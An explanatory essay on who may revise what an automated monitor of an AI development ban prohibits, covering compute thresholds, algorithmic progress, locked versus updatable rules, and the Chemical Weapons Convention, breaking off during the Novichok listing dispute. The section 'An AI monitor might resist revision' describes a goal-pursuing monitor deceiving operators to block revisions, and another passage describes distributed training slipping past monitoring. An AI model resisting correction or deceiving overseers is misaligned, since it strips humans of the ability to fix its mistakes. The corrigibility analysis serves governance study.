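# Who may change what an AI development ban prohibits once an automated monitor enforces it

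## What the monitor stops and what counts as changing it

Under an AI development ban, states forbid anyone to build certain kinds of AI systems. An automated monitor, made up of sensors and software and perhaps itself an AI, would work with the people who run it to detect and stop prohibited development. A monitor might stop every training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer carries out to train a model. If a research group later finds a method that reaches the same capability with a tenth of the computation, a run of 10²³ FLOP would produce the kind of system the states meant to prevent. The monitor would not stop that run, which raises the question of who may lower the limit.

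The revision authority is whoever has the right to change the definition, which is everything that determines what the monitor stops. Any change affects every laboratory at once, and if the monitor acts by itself, there may be no official who could use judgement about an outdated rule. A change that makes the definition prohibit more, such as lowering the limit, is a tightening, and one that makes it prohibit less, such as raising the limit, is a loosening.

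### Why bans count computation

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model learns. The FLOP figure is the total number of operations in the whole process. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from a chip's speed: one Nvidia A100, at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 5,300 of these chips a week.

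States care about what a finished AI system can do, and computation is only a proxy for that. The most detailed draft of a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit capability directly, but they chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. A developer can estimate computation before the run starts, and a cloud provider can check it from outside. Using less computation generally produces a weaker model, so a developer who does so to evade the limit gives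 up some capability.

The proxy is rough, and Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. A monitor that halts every run above a set number relies on that number more than they recommend, because it stops the run before there is a result to study.

A fixed limit on computation also loosens in effect each year if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2. At the threefold rate, a limit L meant to track a fixed capability must fall to L/3ᵗ after t years. The tenfold gain in the opening case equals about two years of average progress. After a little over four years, the limit would have to be 10²² FLOP. The drafters estimate that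 sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, can complete that much computation in roughly a week. They propose restricting research partly to break this trend, so it might not continue under their treaty.

Other developments could justify raising the threshold. Heim and Koessler expect that better understanding may show some large models to be harmless, and that societies may learn to defend themselves against a given level of capability. They note that cheaper chips let more people afford a run of a given size but do not change the risk from that run. They also suggest that regulators review their thresholds at least every couple of months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to build a pause on AI development, calls for an expert panel that meets regularly to revise the limits. The revision authority would therefore have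 regular work, which could include raising the limits as well as lowering them.

### Where the idea of such a monitor comes from

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave an early and unusually complete description of such a monitor. He imagined a system somewhat smarter than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its job would include preventing dangerous technologies until humanity had worked out what it wanted from more advanced AI. It would have a strong inhibition against modifying its own goals and a mandate to hand over control within 200 years. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later described a "High-tech Panopticon", a universal surveillance system. In a passage quoted in Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready*, he thought cheaper cameras and AI-enabled analysis might soon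 make such a system feasible.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe AI Nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. That objection is weaker against a monitor that only counts computation and cuts power. A participant in the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* asked who would control the drones that might force monitoring on unwilling countries, a concern that applies to any version of the monitor.

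No automated monitor exists to enforce an AI development ban. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, but they gather evidence for inspectors and don't stop any activity themselves. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation of chips among possible verification methods, but they would begin with on-site inspectors because owners of present-day chips could probably bypass remote monitoring. The claims below about an automated monitor are therefore inferences from designs and from bans that people enforce.

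### Five layers of a definition

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is only one part of what decides whether a run goes ahead. The definition can be divided into five layers, and someone could change any one of them without changing the others. In the table below, the middle column shows what Scher and colleagues put at each layer, and the right column gives invented examples of changes.

| Layer | In the draft by Scher and colleagues | A possible change |
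|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Prevent the premature creation of superintelligence | States add the prevention of mass unemployment (tightening) |
| Operational definition | A "training run" is any process that optimises a model's parameters | Fine-tuning stops counting as training (loosening) |
| Numerical limits and lists | 10²⁴ FLOP; a list of approved training techniques | The limit falls to 10²³ FLOP (tightening) |
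| Exemptions | Possible carve-outs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests | Drug-discovery models join the carve-outs (loosening) |
| Detection rules | Chip clusters above the capacity of 16 H100s come under monitoring | The line moves from 16 to 160 (loosening) |

The rule for what counts toward a computation limit can matter as much as the limit itself, though the limit will probably get more political attention and the counting rule often looks like bookkeeping. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer spends 9.5 × 10²³ on pre-training, the large initial run, and another 10²³ on fine-tuning the result. If both count, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁴ and the monitor stops the work. If only pre-training counts, the developer is within the limit. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone, because in 2024 fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much computation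 and many downstream developers repeat it on the same model. A recital of the European Union's AI Act favours the cumulative total. Yet Heim and Koessler also report estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as five to twenty times the training computation, so a ban that counts only pre-training could leave out large gains.

Scher and colleagues use a list of *permitted* techniques for mid-sized runs, so adding an entry loosens the ban, whereas adding one to a list of prohibited techniques would tighten it. A voting rule that covers "additions to the list" therefore protects different parties depending on which kind of list the drafters chose.

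Changes to detection rules are the easiest to miss. Owning a cluster larger than the size in the table breaks no rule and only brings the owner under monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares the current threshold, sixteen H100s, to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. By the drafters' figures, a cluster of 16 would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cluster of 160 would need about ten weeks. If the threshold were raised from 16 to 160, the wording of the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would stay the same, but a group with modest funds could break it within three months without being monitored.

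An AI monitor would have further rules of this sort in its software. It would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), which the drafters want to keep lawful. One clue is that training, with the algorithms of 2025, needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. An engineer has to set the speed above which the monitor treats a connection as suspicious. If the monitor keeps interrupting hospitals and banks, that engineer will be under pressure to raise the cut-off. Raising it loosens the ban, whether or not anyone thinks of it as a policy decision.

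### Changes that go by another name

A revision in the strict sense is a change that the revision authority makes to the definition by its set procedure. Interpretation, exemption, non-enforcement and repeal are different acts, usually carried out by different people or bodies, but each can have the same effect. Comparing which runs the monitor would have stopped last month with which it would stop today helps reveal a change, whatever the act is called.

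Interpreting a ban means deciding how its existing words apply to a particular case. If a ban covers research that would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities, someone must rule on whether a new way of filtering training data qualifies, and a few such rulings can greatly change what is prohibited. Scher and colleagues give one division of their technical agency the power both to "interpret and clarify" the categories of restricted research and to "modify" them. They refer modification to a set procedure but name no separate one for interpretation. Members of the governing council can veto both kinds of decision, but a reply to one researcher's question seems much less likely to reach the council than a proposal to change the text.

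An AI monitor also interprets the ban it enforces. In Goertzel's design, the AI Nanny may not change its goals, but it must stay open-minded when thoughtful humans suggest that it might be misinterpreting them. He needed such a clause because he accepted that nobody could specify the goals precisely, and he conceded that the AI might misinterpret the clause as well. Although the wording of the goals stays fixed, anyone who can persuade the AI to reinterpret them can change what it prohibits, a power that no treaty granted.

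An exemption excuses a named actor or use from a rule that stays in place. Adding a new category of exemption to the definition counts as a revision. Granting a permit under an existing category does not, though it may matter more. In the MIRI draft, exemptions can allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for activities that the agency's head considers safe, again subject to the council's veto. Ten generous permits to one country's laboratories would have roughly the same effect as raising the limit for that country alone, whereas raising the general limit would at least benefit everyone.

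An official can also leave the rule unchanged but not apply it. Scher and colleagues' draft requires consensus in the council before inspectors may visit a suspected site at short notice, and the council begins with two members, the United States and China. Read literally, this lets either country block an inspection on its own soil. Officials can also use their discretion to tighten the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are lawful under the draft but need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and either side may refuse. If one side refused every time, the limit in practice would drop a hundredfold, to 10²² FLOP, without a vote or a change to the text. With an automated monitor, non-enforcement might simply mean that the operators agree to ignore an alarm or that nobody repairs a sensor.

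Scher and colleagues sketch conditions for repealing their ban, including a research field with a years-long record of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Goertzel's 200-year term is a repeal with the date fixed in advance. An authority that can revise a ban but not repeal it could have nearly the same effect by raising the limit above any training run developers can afford. Heim and Koessler judged in 2024 that the American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations probably covered no model then in existence. That threshold only required companies to notify the government, but a ban at the same level would have been in force that year and probably stopped none of the models already built.

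### Who proposes, advises, decides and installs

In practice, lowering the limit so that the monitor responds to a new training method involves at least four jobs. Somebody proposes the change, somebody advises on whether the facts support it, somebody decides, and somebody installs the new rule in the monitor.

In the opening case, the MIRI draft would give the advising role to the technical agency, which may test models from declared training runs and should find that 10²³ FLOP now achieves what once took 10²⁴. The agency's head would propose the lower limit. The council would decide, in the sense that any member could veto the proposal, although the head may act alone for thirty days when delay poses a security risk. The agency also determines and updates the verification methods, so its own staff would presumably install the new limit. The same body would then advise, propose and install,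 and the council would rely mainly on evidence that body had gathered.

Combining roles saves time, but it also lets a single mistaken or dishonest office take a change through most of the steps toward adoption. Advisers can hold more power than their title suggests, because a council of diplomats has little basis for rejecting a technical finding it cannot check. If only one office may propose changes, it can keep the old limit in force by proposing nothing, even when the council would prefer a different limit.

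Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that moves by formula, for instance one that always stays a factor of ten below the largest run on record, so that nobody seems to need to decide on changes. They had reporting duties in mind. If a ban used such a formula, whoever supplied its input would influence the limit. A developer with an exemption for one enormous run would raise the limit for every other developer. Heim and Koessler want regulators to keep the right to override the formula.

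When people enforce a ban, installing a rule change is hardly a separate role, because an inspector can read the new rule and apply it. An automated monitor needs an update channel, the technical route by which approved changes reach it. Whoever controls that channel can delay a change the council has approved or install one it has not approved.

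## Deciding what to lock and what to leave open to change

Designers who fear that someone will misuse an update channel can build a monitor without one. The definition of what is banned would then be a locked specification, which nobody can or may change after deployment. An updatable specification is one that somebody can change by a set procedure. States could also lock only part of the definition, for example the purpose, and leave the numbers open to change.

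A lock can be legal or technical. A legal lock removes everyone's right to change the definition, and it works as long as the people with access to the monitor obey the law. A technical lock removes the means of changing the definition, perhaps by fixing the limit in hardware that no software can rewrite. A government that holds the hardware could still replace it, so a technical lock mostly makes changes slow and easy to notice. Nobody has built either kind into an AI monitor, so the arguments about locking rely on constitutional law, draft agreements and theoretical models.

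### The case for a lock

If a legitimate authority can revise the definition of what is banned, so can whoever takes its place. The monitor can stop anyone's AI development, so people will go to great lengths to control that definition. On this argument, if nobody can revise the definition, there is no such control to seize.

The first step holds for almost any channel, because software can verify that a command carries the right cryptographic signature but not that the signer won a fair election or signed freely. A takeover may not even require stolen keys. In March 1933 the German Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. Police had arrested Communist members or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the building, but the Nazis still made sure they got the two-thirds majority that a constitutional amendment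 required.

However, this step leaves out how hard it would be to take over the channel. If a change needs signatures from offices in several rival countries, a usurper must take over several governments instead of one. The argument is right that the channel can fall into the wrong hands, but the voting rule affects how likely that is.

Whether the monitor can stop *anyone* depends on what its designers connect it to. Goertzel's AI Nanny, with its robots and worldwide surveillance, could stop almost anyone. A monitor built on the MIRI draft would mostly reach training in registered data centres. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Somebody who captured a training monitor could therefore stop a rival from training its next model but could not switch off the models it already has.

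The power someone would gain by controlling the monitor might not stay that limited. Barnett argues that if anyone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to control inference, even on small clusters. A monitor with that reach could interrupt the AI services of a bank or a ministry. The case for locking the ban's prohibitions is therefore stronger if the ban has already failed once.

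The layers of the definition also differ in how much someone could gain by seizing control of them. An exemption for one laboratory is worth more to its owner than a higher general limit, which rivals can use too. Locking the list of exemptions would remove much of the incentive to seize control and leave the numerical limits open to correction. Officials would then need some other way to allow harmless work that nobody foresaw.

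Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse chip registers and the tracking of researchers. They answer that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, which would be worse. That is a reason to have a ban, but it doesn't help in choosing between a locked ban and an updatable one. The safeguards they suggest, such as multilateral control and a narrow scope for each authority, would work with either kind of ban.

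### Where the power goes when nobody can revise

The main objection to locking the definition is that power over it moves elsewhere, partly to the people who interpret the locked words.

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, locks some provisions and principles against amendment. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. In 1968 parliament amended the Basic Law so that a statute could allow secret surveillance without notice to the target and replace court review with review by a body that parliament appoints. Opponents argued that Article 79(3) forbade this. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 1970, with three judges dissenting, because it read the article as forbidding parliament to abandon the protected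 principles but not to modify them. A majority of the judges therefore decided how much the lock protected without any change to its text.

People would have similar disputes over a locked monitor. The term "training run" is much more open to interpretation than the number 10²⁴. If the monitor uses an AI model to recognise training, the engineers who label examples for that model also interpret the term, probably with less publicity than a constitutional court.

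Whoever builds a replacement monitor holds the rest of the power to change what the ban prohibits. States that can't revise an outdated monitor can still switch it off and install another, and the builders of the new one can rewrite every layer of its definition. Goertzel's plan makes replacement compulsory by requiring his AI to hand control to a more intelligent one within 200 years. He called that number somewhat arbitrary and said he had no idea what would come afterwards. He also wanted the first AI to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its goals. A replacement monitor built in year 20 would be such a technology, so humans might be able to install it only if the first monitor allowed it.

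This reply weakens the case for a lock but doesn't defeat it. Winning over a court takes longer than sending a signed command, and building a second worldwide monitoring system takes longer still, which gives other states time to notice and object. The lock is least useful when the definition quickly becomes outdated, because even states that support the ban will then want a replacement, and a usurper can join a project that already has respectable backers.

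### How fast a fixed limit decays

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a fixed limit of *L* FLOP permits capabilities that would have needed *L* × *g*ᵗ FLOP at the start.

The threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months gives *g* = 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, which most writers round to 3. With *L* = 10²⁴ and *g* = 3, the limit after five years permits the equivalent of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International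 AI Safety Report 2026*.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a later central estimate of *g* = 6, which is twice as high. They combined scores from 38 tests into one capability scale, measured how much a model's score rises when its developer adds computation but keeps the same training recipe, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to better methods. With *g* = 6, the same limit permits the equivalent of 7.8 × 10²⁷ after five years, about 32 times as much as with *g* = 3.

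The decay would matter well before then. Scher and colleagues list the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times their limit. A developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after about fifteen months if *g* = 3, or about nine months if *g* = 6.

Neither number deserves much confidence. The 2025 estimate depends on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models each, and its plausible range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50. The LLaMA 3.1 family alone gives about 20, and the researchers say they are suspicious of it but have no strong reason to leave it out. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives an estimate of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author adds that his figure might change from day to day.

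Estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed and gets 1.6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later developers reach an existing capability, includes work after pre-training, and gets 16 to 60. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the decay formula to each figure.

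| Estimate | *g* per year | What it covers | Years until a fixed limit of 10²⁴ permits the equivalent of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | Algorithms at fixed data and model size | 9.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | Mostly pre-training | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | All training, including post-training | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | Catching up with an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 1.7 to 1.1 |

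The low figure probably understates the decay for a ban. A monitor that counts FLOP lets a run through whether its efficiency comes from a better algorithm or better data, and Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the progress.

The high figures may overstate it for a different reason, because they can include distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of the computation. Since the MIRI draft leaves existing models running, developers could use distillation to reproduce their abilities with computation below the limit. But once a ban stopped new, larger models from being trained, distillation would help much less with surpassing the existing ones.

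All these rates also come from years when developers kept increasing the size of their runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the same innovation saved more compute at larger scales. According to Epoch AI's summary, moving from an older design, the LSTM, to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Under a ban, lawful runs would stop growing, and so would the savings that come from larger scale. The experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the result to a limit of 10²⁴ is a large extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers under a long constraint might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

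Progress is also uneven from year to year. In the same experiments, the move to the transformer alone accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. A limit might look sound for several years and then lose most of its effect after one publication. An annual review could catch this eleven months late, which is a reason to allow some kind of emergency change even if the ordinary procedure is slow.

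A ban on algorithm research would lower *g*, and Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months needs one. If restrictions halved the pace, so that a threefold saving took two years, *g* would fall from 3 to about 1.7, and the 4.2 years in the table would become 8.4. A completely effective research ban would bring *g* to 1 and end this kind of decay. But the definition of banned research can also go out of date. Scher and colleagues expect that theirs may have to expand to cover other approaches to AI if those begin to look dangerous. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research.

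Fixed rules can also become less effective without any new algorithm. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading and a following AI power in which both keep adding chips. The growing stock of chips would let a country that secretly resumed development catch up sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. In an illustrative case where computation doubles every six months, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later. The monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive to justify after month 18.9, or after month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The specific dates mean little because the inputs are assumptions taken from a scenario, but the model gives a reason to revise detection rules even when the limit on training is still right.

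### Errors and new methods

A lock also preserves whatever the drafters got wrong. Scher and colleagues write that their numerical thresholds are guesses, that many need further study, and that nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous capabilities. Locking the 10²⁴ threshold would make one of these guesses permanent. The ban fails if the threshold is too high, and if it is too low, states give up useful systems for no gain in safety and have no lawful way to get them back.

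Some developments would escape the definition. Barnett discusses distributed training, in which a developer spreads one large run across many small clusters. If each cluster is too small to be monitored, the monitor might not detect the run, however low the limit on its total computation. He suggests restricting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their permitted size. Developers of reasoning models also get better results by running a finished model for longer, and a limit on training doesn't count that computation. An authority that could change only the numerical limit couldn't deal with either case, so drafters who want to keep pace with new methods have to leave the operational definition and the detection rules open to change as well.

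Revising the limit may not keep a ban effective for long if algorithms improve quickly. To hold capability constant at *g* = 6, the authority would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP within five years, and a single A100 chip can perform that much computation in about five days. Barnett expects compute-based control to become infeasible at some point if algorithms keep improving unchecked, for example once a single consumer chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. With rapid progress, an updatable ban would therefore outlast a locked one by only a few years unless research restrictions also worked. A lock would do little damage for a decade if progress were very slow. The right to revise matters most between those extremes, and current estimates of *g* are too uncertain to show where in that range a real ban would fall.

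### An AI monitor might resist revision

The monitor discussed so far simply applies whatever rule it has. One that plans and pursues goals might not let people fix a mistake in those goals. Goertzel heard this objection to the AI Nanny and admitted that he had no perfect solution. He was more confident that the Nanny wouldn't drift into tyranny, because a system built to pursue certain goals has no reason to exchange them for others.

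That stability causes the trouble. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to build an agent that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. By default, an agent that maximises some quantity judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has. Suppose a monitor assigns a value of 100 to enforcing the present definition and expects only 40, by the same measure, if it accepts a revision. It would then gain 60 by blocking the revision, which it might do by deceiving the operators.

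One proposed remedy is to add 60 to the agent's score whenever an authorised revision arrives. This offsets its loss, so it gains nothing by preventing or provoking a revision. But Soares and colleagues found that an agent indifferent to revision has no reason to keep the update channel working, or to build the channel into any new system it creates. They examined several such designs, and none met all their requirements. Their analysis is mathematical and concerns idealised agents, so it can't show how often a real AI monitor would resist revision. It does show that writing "accept authorised changes" into an agent's goals is harder than it sounds.

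An AI that resists changes to the definition would defend it against usurpers, which might appeal to someone who wants a lock, but it would also defend the drafters' mistakes. Goertzel added a possible safeguard, a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance. But the AI itself would estimate what the majority would oppose, and it might not classify refusing a revision as an action.

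A monitor that only compares a FLOP count with a stored number has no goals to protect, so the problem doesn't arise. States that want to keep the power to revise the ban therefore have a reason to prefer the simplest monitor that can do the job. But a developer with a new method will find a simple monitor easier to evade.

### Whether the revision rule needs its own lock

Suppose states lock the purpose of the ban and let a council change everything else by a two-thirds vote. If that includes the revision rule, the council can delete the sentence that protects the purpose with one two-thirds vote and then change the purpose with another.

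Article V of the United States Constitution provides that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but it doesn't expressly protect that provision from amendment. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law doesn't list itself among the things it protects from amendment either. Most German constitutional lawyers hold that it protects itself by implication, since it would otherwise be pointless.

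The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that a rule for making changes can't validly replace itself, because the new rule would draw its authority from a rule that it contradicts. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the philosopher and lawyer Peter Suber answered that legal systems do this anyway. On Suber's account, the new rule is valid because officials and citizens accept it as law, even if it can't be logically derived from the old one.

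People can accept or reject an unwritten rule that protects a lock from repeal, and a court can enforce one. Ordinary software would carry out a vote to repeal the lock and then a vote to change the purpose it protected, unless an engineer had written a rule against it. So if the ban's purpose is to be fixed under an automated monitor, the clause that fixes it has to explicitly protect itself too, and the software has to reject any command to change either.

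Locking the whole revision rule would go too far, though. If the rule names particular states or offices, it can become unusable when one of them leaves or ceases to exist, which locks the rest of the definition by accident. In Nomic, a game Suber invented in which players take turns changing the rules, some rules start out immutable, but the players can make one mutable by unanimous vote and then amend it in the ordinary way. A treaty could likewise make it harder to change who decides than to change a number. Even the German lock can be undone, since Article 146 provides that the Basic Law lapses when the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

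### Designs between a full lock and free revision

The most familiar compromise is to fix the ban's purpose and let its limits change, roughly as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. This has a particular weakness when a simple automated monitor enforces only the numerical limits. An authority could raise the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the monitor would allow the runs the ban was meant to prevent, even though the text still prohibited superintelligence. Fixing the purpose works only if a court or inspector compares each new number with it and can block the change before installation. This again gives power to an interpreter, although the interpreter can only refuse changes and can't write them.

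States could instead lock a timetable that lowers the limit by a factor of three each year without a vote. This removes both the prize and the delay, but the drafters must choose *g* in advance. If they choose 3 and the true figure is 6, the limit will be 32 times too high after five years. The opposite mistake would make it 32 times too low.

Under a tighten-only design, the authority may lower the limit but never raise it. A developer who captures the authority then can't use it to permit a forbidden run, and the definition can still follow algorithmic progress. But a government whose laboratories already own the strongest lawful models could tighten the limit to keep others from catching up. The design also makes errors hard to repair. Suppose the authority lowers the limit sixfold each year for three years when *g* is actually 3. The limit is then eight times stricter than intended. If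 the authority makes no further changes, algorithmic progress cancels the excess strictness in about 1.9 years. The more a research ban slows that progress, the longer the error lasts, and if *g* is close to 1 it is effectively permanent.

An expiry date forces states to reconsider a definition that nobody would otherwise review. Goertzel wanted one because he thought a permanent or very long constraint on new technology was undesirable, though the abstract of his 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for an AI Nanny that holds back superintelligence forever. If a ban lapses unless states renew it, any state with a veto over renewal can end it by doing nothing, or demand concessions as the date approaches. The end may also come suddenly. If computation doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, developers would come out of a five-year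 pause with about a thousand times as much computation as they had at the start.

The expiry date could apply to loosenings instead. A higher limit or a new exemption would lapse after, say, two years unless the authority renewed it, so disagreement would return the monitor to the stricter rule. This protects the ban better than an expiry date on the whole treaty, but it can't undo what developers built in the meantime. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models, the numbers that make up the finished system, take up around one terabyte, and that states may be unable to prove to one another that they have deleted every copy. A mistaken loosening may therefore leave a dangerous model in existence after the stricter rule returns, while a mistaken tightening prevents people from building things only as long as it lasts. This is a good reason to require more votes and more time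 for loosening than for tightening.

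## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a fixed ban with a changeable list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a fixed purpose and lists of chemicals that its 193 members can change. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the treaty. The members appear to have changed the lists only once, after an attack with a nerve agent that wasn't on them. The change took effect 600 days after the first proposal, and Russia, which many governments blamed for the attack, wrote part of the new text.

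### The ban and the schedules

Article II of the Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, whatever its origin or method of production, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, including riot control. A water company may therefore keep tonnes of chlorine, but an army that puts chlorine into shells has made a chemical weapon.

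The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine which ones fall under its main rules on declaration and inspection. Schedule 1 covers the most dangerous, including sarin, VX and mustard gas. The introduction to the schedules, in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons.

A new nerve agent is therefore illegal as a weapon from the day someone invents it, whether or not it is on the schedules. Listing it late weakens verification, because a laboratory that makes small amounts of an unlisted agent does not have to declare them and inspectors have no routine reason to visit. The schedules belong mainly with the detection rules among the layers of a definition.

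### Two routes for changing the treaty

The general purpose criterion is part of the treaty's main text, which states can change only by amendment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV Amendments*, any member may propose an amendment, but a special conference meets to consider it only if at least a third of the members, currently 65, ask for one within 30 days. The conference adopts the amendment if a majority of all members vote for it and none votes against. Every state that voted yes must then ratify it, so a government that can't win ratification at home holds it up for everyone. Thirty days after the last of these states ratifies, the amendment binds all members, including those that abstained, which is unusual for a treaty.

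Paragraphs 4 and 5 of the article set out a simplified procedure for changing the annexes. It can be used only for administrative or technical changes, and every change to the Annex on Chemicals, which contains the schedules, must go through it. Some annex provisions are excluded, including the rules for challenge inspections, in which one member demands a short-notice inspection on another's territory, and two sections of the annex on confidential information. Changing these provisions requires an ordinary amendment, so states kept their veto over changes to the rules for the most intrusive inspections and to some protections of their secrets.

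A simplified change starts when a member sends a proposal to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff. The Director-General passes it to all members and has 60 days from receipt to evaluate its consequences. The 41-member Executive Council has 90 days from receipt to recommend adoption or rejection. Its substantive decisions need two thirds of the whole Council, or 28 votes.

The Council's recommendation to approve or reject a change stands if no member objects within 90 days of receiving it. If any member objects, the question goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, which meets every year and gives each member a vote. The Conference seeks consensus first and, if that fails, decides by two thirds of the members present and voting. An approved change takes effect for all members 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference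 sets another period. Members don't have to ratify the change and can't opt out of it.

A single objecting state can force a vote and cause a long delay, but it can't block a change that two thirds of the others want. The Council's role is advisory, but its recommendation becomes the decision if nobody objects. The procedure has no provision for emergency changes. If the Council uses its full 90 days and nobody objects, a proposal takes effect after about 360 days.

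Article XV applies the same voting rule to adding a chemical and to removing one. A mistaken loosening is generally harder to repair than a mistaken tightening, but under this treaty, removing a nerve agent from Schedule 1 would end the controls that come with listing and leave the weapon illegal. If an automated monitor enforced only the list, removing an entry would in effect permit the chemical, and the same voting rule would be much riskier.

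The annex that contains the schedules also contains the guidelines for deciding which chemicals belong on them. As paragraph 4 of Article XV is worded, states could change those guidelines through the same simplified procedure they use to change the entries. They can't use that procedure to change the procedure itself, because Article XV is in the treaty's main text.

### From the Salisbury attack to a longer list

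On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A second exposure followed in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, and the two incidents led to a death. OPCW experts confirmed the identity of the chemical, a Novichok nerve agent that was on none of the convention's schedules. The Soviet Union had developed the Novichok family during the Cold War. *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) reports that the United States and many other countries accused Russian military intelligence of the attack. Russia denied the accusation.

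Specialists already knew about these agents, which Vil Mirzayanov, a whistleblower from the Soviet chemical weapons programme, had described in a 2008 book. Yet according to the OPCW's *Opening Remarks of the Director-General* (2019), no state had asked to change the schedules since the treaty came into force. States took far longer to propose a change than to decide on one. Setting a deadline for each step of a procedure does not shorten the wait for a proposal unless some office also has a duty to propose changes when the evidence calls for them.

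Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018. Each family is a formula with interchangeable parts, and every permitted combination counts as listed, so the two entries cover a great many compounds.

Russia attacked the proposal as too narrow and politically motivated. In his speech to the Council, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*, Russian representative Shulgin (2019) recalled that Russia had sent the OPCW's scientific advisers over 300 pages on several hundred compounds in May 2018. He complained that the Director-General had ignored further Russian material in the evaluation. He also objected that one of the proposal's two examples was about three times as heavy as known agents of its kind and might not exist.

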